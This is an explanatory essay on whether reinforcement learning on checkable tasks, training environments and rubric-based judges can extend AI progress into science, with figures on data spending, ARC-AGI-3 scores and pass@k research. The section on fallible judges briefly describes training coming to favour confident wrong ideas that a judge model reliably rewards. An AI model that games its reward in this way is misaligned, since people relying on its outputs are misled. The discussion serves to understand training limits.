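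A model can write tasks too. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a simple loop in which a model invents new tasks in a field, tries to solve them, and trains on the reasoning behind the solutions that a reliable checker confirms. The loop can run to millions of tasks, but without the checker the model would also train on its own mistakes.

As the last step, Betker expects laboratories to add the good attempts from reinforcement learning to the next model's pretraining data, which it learns to imitate. That model would then start from a higher level and could practise on harder problems. He thinks this makes worries about a data shortage misplaced. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories already reuse the records of earlier runs in this way. As evidence that focused training matters, they point out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained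 model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months the company's gains came from what it did after pretraining.

### Amodei's argument

Amodei has set out one of the fullest public arguments that the routine will keep working. In his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, he began with "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it, he argued that clever new methods matter very little and that seven other things matter a lot: the amount of computing power, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. If this is right, a laboratory entering a new field needs more of the same inputs rather than a new idea.

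Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, took a similar view in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He predicted in 2025 that people looking back from 2035 would see no new fundamental ideas after the transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), large-scale pretraining and reasoning.

Amodei's next premise is that reinforcement learning improves as steadily as pretraining does. Other companies have published results in which a model's score on mathematics contests rises with the logarithm of how long they train it, and he says Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points. For example, if increasing training from 1,000 to 10,000 hours raised a score from 40% to 55%, 100,000 hours would raise it to about 70%. A laboratory can keep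 making gains of that size only while it can afford ten times as much training for each one. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. As Patel pointed out, there is no publicly known scaling law for reinforcement learning, and contests with definite answers are the easiest case.

Amodei then argues that training on a broad range of tasks also improves performance on tasks outside the training. GPT-1, the first of OpenAI's GPT models, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor learned from a wide range of web pages and started to generalise. He expects reinforcement learning to repeat this as laboratories move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. This is only one precedent, but there is also some direct evidence. Betker notes that models trained to think harder about mathematics and programming also did much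 better on tests of law, biology and economics. But one of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks, though easy to make, do not carry over as well to other abilities. Patel raised a deeper objection, which he associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton, that a system with a human ability to learn would not need so many custom environments.

Finally, Amodei says that training on verifiable tasks already substantially improves models on non-verifiable ones. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* gives some support from another laboratory. It describes how three OpenAI researchers, after a two-month sprint, had a model that reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They used general reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, without a proof-checking program.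 An olympiad proof is still much easier to judge than a research programme, because experts can read it and agree on whether it is right.

He bases his 90% odds of a country of geniuses within ten years on these premises. He is more confident about coding, where he expected AI to do the whole job within one or two years. For non-verifiable tasks, he doubts how far skill will carry over from verifiable ones. In the bad case he can imagine, AI masters everything verifiable and much of that skill carries over, but not all of it.

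The 90% is a judgement and he does not derive it from the premises, so a reader who finds them plausible could still reasonably arrive at 60%. The premise about non-verifiable tasks matters most for science. If it is false, laboratories would have only a very good way to train AI on work that somebody can check, even if all the other premises are true.

### What laboratories spend, and who is selling

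If ability follows investment, the amount laboratories spend matters, but nobody outside them knows the total. *Feeding the machine* reports rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that put 2025 spending on training data at more than $10 billion, most of it by about five companies.

The figures for single sellers are firmer. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build general AI models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, adds that Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. That would be roughly $400 million in six months to doctors, lawyers, writers and scientists. Chinese laboratories also buy from American sellers. EconoTimes'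 *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with them.

Barber and Denain, Kourabi and Patel, and 虎嗅网 give prices for individual items:

| What a laboratory buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to about $20,000 |
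| A working copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| A close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| A record of one user's actions in an app (China) | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, or about $150 to $440 |

An exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply rival laboratories, but data and environments are still cheap compared with computing power. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and they put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion. A laboratory with that sort of budget could afford to build environments for many fields, including some with a small market. Cost is therefore unlikely to keep laboratories from applying the method to most sciences, though they still have to want to spend the money there.

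Much of the public case for training environments comes from the people who sell them. In *Sweatshop data is over* (2025), Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil of Mechanize, which sells them, argue that good environments are now the bottleneck in AI progress. They make the fair point that Google's AlphaGo Zero was trained with more computing power than GPT-3, yet could only play the board game Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code and translate languages. The main difference was what each had trained on.

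The same goes for the company's estimate of computing costs. Mechanize assumes that a laboratory reuses each task five times, at a total computing cost of $2,400, which makes $2,000 seem a sensible price for the task itself. But it also assumes a price of $15 per million tokens, which is closer to what laboratories have charged customers than to what running a model costs them, so the true computing cost may be much smaller. Mechanize advertises on Hsu's podcast, and Labelbox, another seller of environments, sponsored Patel's interview with Amodei. Listeners therefore hear the case for environments more often than the case against, though that doesn't make the sellers' arguments wrong.

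Besiroglu and colleagues concede that they expect current methods to get AI as far as proving theorems and solving hard puzzles, but not as far as open-ended work whose quality is hard to verify. For example, a simple scoring script can't tell whether a model would put together a convincing legal argument and win in court. Their remedy is better environments that simulate the real world faithfully, so the concession partly promotes their own product. Still, Amodei identifies the same difficulty.

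Laboratories have also found that spending more doesn't reliably make models more capable. 虎嗅网 reported in November that laboratories had begun to measure the return on the data they buy by training with and without a batch and comparing the results. It also reported that they had blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test in which a check of 138 problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. One of Barber and Denain's founders said that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard.

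### ARC-AGI-3 and other targets

The ARC Prize Foundation designs its tests to resist this kind of training, so they are a hard test of the laboratories' case. In ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, a few controls and no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning, over at least six levels that get harder. The foundation tries to make each game unlike the others and unlike existing video games, and it keeps many of them private. People can solve all of the games, and the foundation scores AI by how many actions it needs compared with people, which penalises blind trial and error.

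At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* showed that newer models did no better in May, but scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | When | Standard set-up | OpenAI's adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
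| Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Summer 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, GPT-6 Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for promoting the higher score. In an earlier dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol, covered by The Decoder, OpenAI had argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the adapted score is at least as relevant to the training claim, because that claim is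 about what a laboratory can build, and a laboratory can build the memory as well as the model.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the adapted set-up at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The players were about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles, so the result shows that the model is better than a typical person, but not necessarily better than a good puzzle-solver. The result still surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it could finish the games.

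How much this result supports the laboratories' case depends on how OpenAI achieved it. The foundation suspects that models beat the two earlier ARC tests because they had practised, by accident or design, on huge numbers of similar tasks. Its evidence includes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the ARC code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. If OpenAI trained on thousands of invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the result shows how quickly focused training can teach a model a new kind of task. If it didn't, the model carried over skills from other training to a remarkable degree. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but either would support the claim about training. ARC Prize, which does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Success at them therefore shows more about a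 model's ability to explore and work out unfamiliar rules than about its ability to choose a goal when none is built in.

The evidence is more mixed for tasks closer to ordinary work. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of occupational tasks, human experts compare a model's work with another expert's and pick the better one. Kourabi and Patel report that in January the best model, GPT-5.2, tied or won 71% of the time. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November trial in which six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch is one small employer with its own standards, but the models it tried were much stronger than GPT-5.2. The trial suggests that a model can score well on separate, well-described tasks and still fall short in a job, where people expect a worker to notice what the instructions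 left out.

### Forecasts and their record

Some of the laboratories' dated forecasts can now be checked. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. In February he said this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, though he claimed it only for "some places" and called it a very weak criterion. An engineer's job includes testing features, setting up computing clusters and writing memos, so AI can write 90% of the lines while doing much less than 90% of the work. He also makes a stronger forecast, that AI will do software engineering from end to end, and expects this between February 2027 and February 2028.

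Anthropic has projected that in 2027 systems like Claude will be able to find, on their own, breakthroughs that would otherwise take years. This nearly happened early in mathematics, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Claude worked on that proof with a mathematician rather than alone, but few people would have expected even this much by then. Hsu, who doesn't work at a frontier laboratory, said at the end of December 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if models were extremely good at mathematics and physics by the end of 2026. He was right about mathematics at least, and GPT-6 Astra's 49 correct physics calculations out of 50 are consistent with what he said about physics.

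OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from now. In September 2026 the company said it had reached an earlier goal, an automated research "intern", although by its own estimate its agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI decides what counts as an intern or a researcher and whether it has built one, so someone outside the company will need to check any announcement in 2028. But the target no longer looks fanciful.

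Some insiders have been too cautious. In 2025, McGrew expected progress on reasoning to become slower and slower as laboratories used up the easy improvements. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 between May and September 2026 is hard to reconcile with that, at least so far. That jump and ARC Prize's mistaken expectation about efficiency suggest that recent forecasts for checkable tasks have usually predicted too little progress.

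Almost every forecast that has come due was about code, mathematics or a test with a definite score, areas where Amodei already had little doubt. His forecast about discoveries like CRISPR does not come due until about 2036.

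## The case that this method will leave important abilities out of reach

Amodei's forecast runs to 2036, but sceptics are already judging it by how the models learn. Some think the laboratories are scaling up the wrong thing.

### Learning the way people do

A new office worker learns Excel mostly by using it, perhaps with help from a colleague, whereas a laboratory teaches it to a model by paying for a working copy of the program, hundreds of tasks and a script to score them. When Patel interviewed Amodei, he raised an objection that he attributed, with some hesitation, to Sutton: a system that learned as people do would not need billions of dollars of data and computing power, plus purpose-built environments, to learn Excel or a web browser. If laboratories have to teach models such skills one by one, the models probably lack something basic that people have.

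Amodei replied that the aim is to train on a wide range of tasks, and that practice on enough of them should carry over to the rest, as training on varied text did for GPT-2. He also thinks it is a mistake to single out reinforcement learning, because pretraining is just as wasteful with data. Models train on trillions of words, and someone who takes in 30,000 words a day would need more than 90,000 years to get through one trillion.

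Amodei called this a puzzle, but guessed that it probably doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, whereas evolution has already given a baby's brain a lot of structure, so he placed pretraining somewhere between evolution and what one person learns in a lifetime. He added that a trained model can learn quickly from its context, the text in front of it, which can run to a million tokens. Patel asked why, in that case, anyone still builds environments to train models to use Slack. Amodei said he could speak only for Anthropic, and returned to his point about breadth. That explains Anthropic's aim, but not why a model should need so much more practice than a person to gain breadth.

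Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up SSI, doubts that evolution explains why people can learn from less data than models. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, he accepted that evolution may have prepared us for seeing and moving, which would help explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But our ancestors had no use for algebra or code, and people still learn both from far fewer examples than models need. He infers that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

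Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever says models are like a more extreme version of the first, because laboratories collect every competition problem and then generate variations. He also suspects that researchers choose environments with the published tests in mind. This could explain why a model that does brilliantly on a hard test can also introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

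Sutskever has a stake in this too. His company, SSI, has raised $3 billion, and he says he has ideas about better learning that he can't discuss openly. He thinks the problem can probably be solved, since people are proof that better learning is possible.

Sutton has since made his own case in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* (2026). He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from experience. Sutton called synthetic data "a big mistake" because of what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind or simulator, partly because it contains so many other minds. A program that generates training data creates a small world that leaves out things like the wear in a robot's motors or what an investor across the table is thinking.

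Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. Before a laboratory could generate training data for this, someone would have to work out what the right data was. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies have trained mostly in simulation and done well. Javed answered that engineers had to build those simulators, find where they differed from real roads and correct them, probably several times. Few problems have a team of engineers to do this. He would rather have an agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience.

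Sutton and Javed also object that a model stops learning once people start to use it, because its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. Javed contrasts this with people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. A laboratory could keep adjusting a model's weights after each conversation, but doing this naively destroys much of what the model learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable". He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change with each new example, and keep adding new random units to the network. By Javed's account, a laboratory would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods, and Oak Lab only hopes to show over the next couple of years that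 they work.

Results from 2026 have weakened part of this case. Sutton said that AI can plan in Go or in a Lean proof because people supply the rules, and that no system yet learns the rules of its world and then plans with them. The ARC-AGI-3 games come close to testing that ability, and in OpenAI's adapted set-up GPT-6 Astra played them more efficiently than the median player, with fixed weights and using only its context and its notes. So a model can learn some unfamiliar things about as fast as people do, although outsiders don't know how many similar games it had practised, and learning a short game is very different from a five-year apprenticeship. Sutskever's claim that models do better on tests than at useful work has held up better. In Epoch AI's November trial, none of six leading models met the standard for an employee.

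Slow learning also doesn't put a task out of reach if the system can practise as much as it needs. AlphaGo Zero needed more games than a person would, but it could play millions against itself. The objection is strongest where there is little to practise on, as with many questions in frontier science. A physicist may have to form a view about a new material from four measurements, two of which disagree.

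### New abilities or better odds

A different objection is that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. To test this, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If attempts are independent and each has a chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would almost always fail it on an ordinary test, which allows one attempt. But in 256 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99.4%. Scoring a model on hundreds of attempts therefore comes closer to measuring what it can do at all than scoring it on one, which measures how reliable it is.

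In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used this measure to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with exact checks. They tested several open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the score for one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

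Training can raise a model's average score on single attempts while lowering the share of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose a test has one geometry problem and one probability problem. Before training, the model solves the geometry problem 20% of the time and the probability problem 2% of the time, for an average of 11%. Training reinforces the approach that works in geometry, so the model now solves the geometry problem 90% of the time but never solves the probability problem. Its average has risen to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the geometry problem.

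Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models solved. The base model solved 25 of these, and for 24 it produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that a base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have produced them itself. Training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve, but a laboratory at the frontier has no stronger model to copy.

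Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* after examining the internal features of a small model. A short run of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features related to layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When the researchers turned up those features by hand in the base model, its share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the 17.5% achieved by training. They also took 29 school mathematics problems that a related model got right only after training, and found that its base model could solve each one within 64 attempts. This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it sounds, because the base model already solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average. Much longer training did produce a modest real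 gain, raising the share of correct answers, regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

One of the main replies to Yue and colleagues is that longer training could change their result, a possibility they left open. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on some 136,000 tasks. To stop the model's answers from becoming too alike too early, as in the two-problem example, the researchers penalised it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, and periodically replaced that version with a newer one. Single-attempt scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Either side's account could explain gains in single-attempt scores.

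Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a 2010 browser game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tapes they carry, and they invented a programming language for it that no model could have seen. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After the model improved slightly, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps it still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

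The model failed in all 12,800 attempts at the 100 test problems. If each attempt had had even a 0.1% chance of success, the odds of that would have been about three in a million. A sceptic could still argue that the ability was there but even rarer, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so with enough attempts even a very bad one would eventually write a correct proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this. "Could already do" therefore has to mean within a number of attempts that somebody could realistically make.

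Long tasks show how both sides could be right. Suppose a task needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will complete the task about 12% of the time. Training has then given the model what is in practice a new ability, without teaching it any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning in roughly this way.

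Experiments with agents, which act over many turns and see what happens, give this idea some support. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions that need one search to find out what to search for next, such as the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts, the base model could answer 77 of 100 questions and the trained one 81. It gained five and lost one. That is thin evidence, since six tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 22% of the time. The comparison with a model that had learned by imitating expert searches on the same questions is firmer. Nine questions were solvable only by the model trained with rewards, and one only by the imitator. (The trained model gained nothing overall in mathematics, but its training had included none.)

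In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported a larger effect in November, though not quite the one in the 20-step example. Their trained agents stayed ahead of the base models as the number of attempts grew, but their individual steps were no better on average. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the trained model chose the better move in only 42.8% of matched situations. After the researchers inserted a mistake, that rose to 65.7%, and the trained model went on to finish the game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. This is good evidence for Betker's view that models learn to recover from their own errors through reinforcement learning. The practical downside is that much of the agents' advantage disappeared when they had only a few turns, and some tasks, such as a bank transfer, don't allow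 a second try.

Combining skills is harder to teach than recovering from mistakes. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill but usually still failed at problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning taught a model to solve problems that chain three to five parts, up from two, but only if the model had first seen some worked two-part examples. Without them it made no progress, even though it could do each part. The paper notes that another study found the opposite, so the question is still open. Problems that need a new kind of strategy are the hardest. *OMEGA* found accuracy near zero on most of them, and the models trained by Sun and colleagues also struggled with them, despite coping well with harder versions of familiar problems.

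Almost all of these experiments use models thousands of times cheaper to train than the best ones, and outsiders can't repeat them on GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI hasn't released its base model. But the objection looks much weaker than it did in 2025 as a limit on what laboratories can achieve in mathematics. Nobody thinks a base model would have produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 256 attempts. Because laboratories feed good attempts back into pretraining, solutions that were once too rare to find can become common enough to reinforce, so repeated selection can take a model far beyond its original abilities.

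Hsu said in the summer that until a model invents something wholly new, it is clearly not as good as the best mathematicians. But he also reported, with sympathy, Tao's suggestion that human researchers mostly recombine ideas too, sometimes without remembering where they picked them up. If Tao is right, being limited to recombination is a smaller handicap than it sounds. The finding about new strategies still stands for small models, and we can't tell from the successes in mathematics how often large models come up with a new strategy rather than a very long combination of old ones.

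### Paying for one field at a time

Hsu says that models would ideally improve by generating their own reasoning and checking the results. Instead, he sees developers using brute force, buying expert-made data to fix one weakness after another. He considers this data a much tighter bottleneck than code, since the program that runs a large model's training may be only a few hundred lines long.

One objection is that every new field will need its own experts and engineers, so progress will slow as laboratories run out of either. Javed asks who would produce the synthetic data if all the engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic went on holiday. Huang had suggested that a laboratory could measure which dataset improves the model most. That works for choosing between datasets, but somebody still has to think of them.

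Chetan Rane of Scale AI, a company that sells such data, describes much the same pattern in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026). He said that more than half of the company's training work in February involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. To teach a model to use banking websites, for example, trainers have to build versions of almost every step a customer might take. Rane said there is proof of some carry-over to new situations, "but there are fundamental limitations". He also sees the laboratories' models becoming less alike, as some companies concentrate on coding and others on business customers. A laboratory's choice of what to train on would matter less if practice carried over easily. However, Rane's company has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells more environments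 if carry-over is weak.

The number of problems experts can write is unlikely to be the first limit. Suppose only 30 people in the world can write good problems in some area of physics, and a laboratory wants 1,000 problems that take a day each. Split evenly, that is about seven weeks' work per person. Even at $2,000 a problem, the total cost is $2 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on computing. However, many of the 30 would say no, and the laboratory would have to repeat the process for the next area of physics.

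Laboratories can also get more use from the problems they buy by combining them. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. After training on pairs, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary training. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. So laboratories can keep making harder problems from old, checked ones for some time, at least in fields where one exact answer can be used in another question.

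The results so far show no sign of a shortage of expert-made data. In the summer, Hsu expected progress to hold up for the next year or so, and his contacts at the laboratories saw no slowdown. GPT-6 Astra's results in physics and the proofs in mathematics came later. Anyone who argued in 2025 that this data was about to run out was wrong about the timing. But a good year in mathematics is weak evidence about fields where each problem takes longer to write or where the answer has to come from a slow experiment.

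Experts also can't write down what they don't know. They can set a problem that nobody has solved, and a model can still learn from it if its answers can be checked and it sometimes succeeds. It is much less clear what a laboratory should buy to teach a model to choose research problems well. If it paid 30 theorists to explain how they picked their last project, some accounts would contradict each other, a few would be self-flattering, and the laboratory would still have no correct answers against which to grade the model's choices.

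## Training AI on tasks with no exact check

A laboratory could ask experienced scientists to grade a model's choice of research problems, but their grades would be slow, expensive and sometimes wrong. Another AI model could do the grading more cheaply, and researchers spent much of 2025 and 2026 finding out how far a model can improve that way.

### Degrees of verifiability

Checks differ in how much they cost, how long they take and how often they are wrong, and experts may disagree about what a good answer is. Tasks therefore don't divide neatly into those with a checker and those without one.

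| Task | Cost of one check | Delay | Errors | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Almost nothing | Seconds to hours | Almost none | Nearly complete |
| A small web application | A little testing | Minutes | Some missed bugs | High |
| The facts in an essay | Hours of reading | Hours or days | Some | High |
| A short story | One reader's time | Minutes | Hard to define | Moderate |
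| A new diet | A large trial | Years | Considerable | High |
| A research programme | No accepted check | Decades | Unknown | Often low |

Some tasks have an agreed test that is slow, while others are quick to judge but the judges disagree. Testing a new diet, like testing a new drug, takes years. A short story takes ten minutes to read, but readers differ on how good it is. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) puts the agreement among experts who judge creative writing at a kappa of about 0.6. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If two critics each pick the better of two stories, and would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree 80% of the time, since (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A judge model that copied one critic perfectly would still disagree with the other on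 about one pair in five.

### Wei's claim about what AI will learn

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to check. He says training is easy when everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the score closely follows the quality of the solution and can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the best predictor of progress is whether an AI can practise a task, which requires that it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward.

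Wei's examples of work that takes longer to check than to produce include factual essays and diets. But people can often make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand. If a programmer spends a day writing tests for a piece of software, a computer can then use them to check thousands of attempts at writing it.

Wei's best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. A program can quickly measure any proposed arrangement, and a slightly smaller outer hexagon gets a slightly better score, so the problem meets all five conditions. Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that his prediction was, if anything, too cautious, because a proof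 is either right or wrong and so doesn't meet his fifth condition.

His other evidence is that most of the tests people have proposed for AI are easy to check, and that AI has solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because he also says that a test that didn't meet his first four conditions would have trouble becoming popular. The list of popular tests therefore contains hardly any tasks that could count against his claim.

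Some tasks are easy to check but hard to learn. A safe with a 12-digit code shows at once whether a guess is right, but a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, so practice doesn't help. The robot-factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues had the same problem until the researchers gave partial credit. Wei's fifth condition covers both the safe and the puzzles.

AI also does well at some tasks that are hard to check. Language models learned to write letters and summarise reports largely by imitating people, without a checker. How easily AI learns a task therefore also depends on how much good human work it can imitate. Wei's claim is more plausible for performance beyond the human level, where the model has nobody to copy and depends much more on the score.

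### Why a fallible judge limits discovery

Suppose a model proposes 10,000 explanations for a puzzling result, and 1% of them are right. A judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, which would be very good for a human referee. The judge accepts 95 of the 100 right ideas, but also 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones. The share of accepted ideas that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

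or about 16%. If the judge were an exact checker, every accepted idea would be right.

The result is so poor because right ideas are rare. If half of the ideas had been right, as might be true of a class's homework, 95% of the ideas the same judge accepted would be right. If 10% had been right, 68% of the accepted ideas would be. A judge model can therefore do very well in tests on ordinary questions and still be unreliable at the frontier, where most new ideas are wrong. For 90% of the accepted ideas to be right in the original example, the judge could accept only about one in every 940 wrong ideas.

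Asking more judges helps if they make different mistakes. With two independent judges of the same quality, about 78% of the ideas that both accept are right, and with three, nearly 99% of the ideas that all accept are right. But two models that learned from similar text are likely to accept many of the same wrong ideas, so the real improvement would be smaller.

A fallible judge is still very useful if a reliable test comes afterwards. A laboratory that tested all 590 accepted ideas would find 95 right ones, about one for every six tests. Without the judge, it would need about 100 tests for each right idea.

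The same numbers are more worrying in training, where the model earns a reward whenever the judge accepts an idea. About 84% of the rewards would go to wrong ideas. A right idea is still 19 times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so at first training would mostly push the model in the right direction. But the 5% acceptance rate for wrong ideas is an average. If the judge always accepts one kind of wrong idea, perhaps those that cite a famous theorem in a confident tone, that kind will earn rewards more reliably than right ideas, and training will eventually favour it.

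### How a rubric replaces the checker

Before rubrics became common, laboratories usually used reward models to train AI on tasks without a checker. A reward model learns from many human choices between pairs of answers, then gives each new answer a single score. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that reward models need very many comparisons and tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting.

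A rubric instead lists what a good answer should contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, notes that teachers have long marked work this way. In the most detailed rubrics, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. "Is this good medical advice?" might become a dozen smaller questions, some of which a judge model can answer quite reliably.

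Gunjal and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 20,000 medical questions, and another on about 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote between 7 and 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers to the question, and OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini judged each answer against the criteria. In the simplest version, the reward r is

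r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Training then proceeds as it does with a checker.

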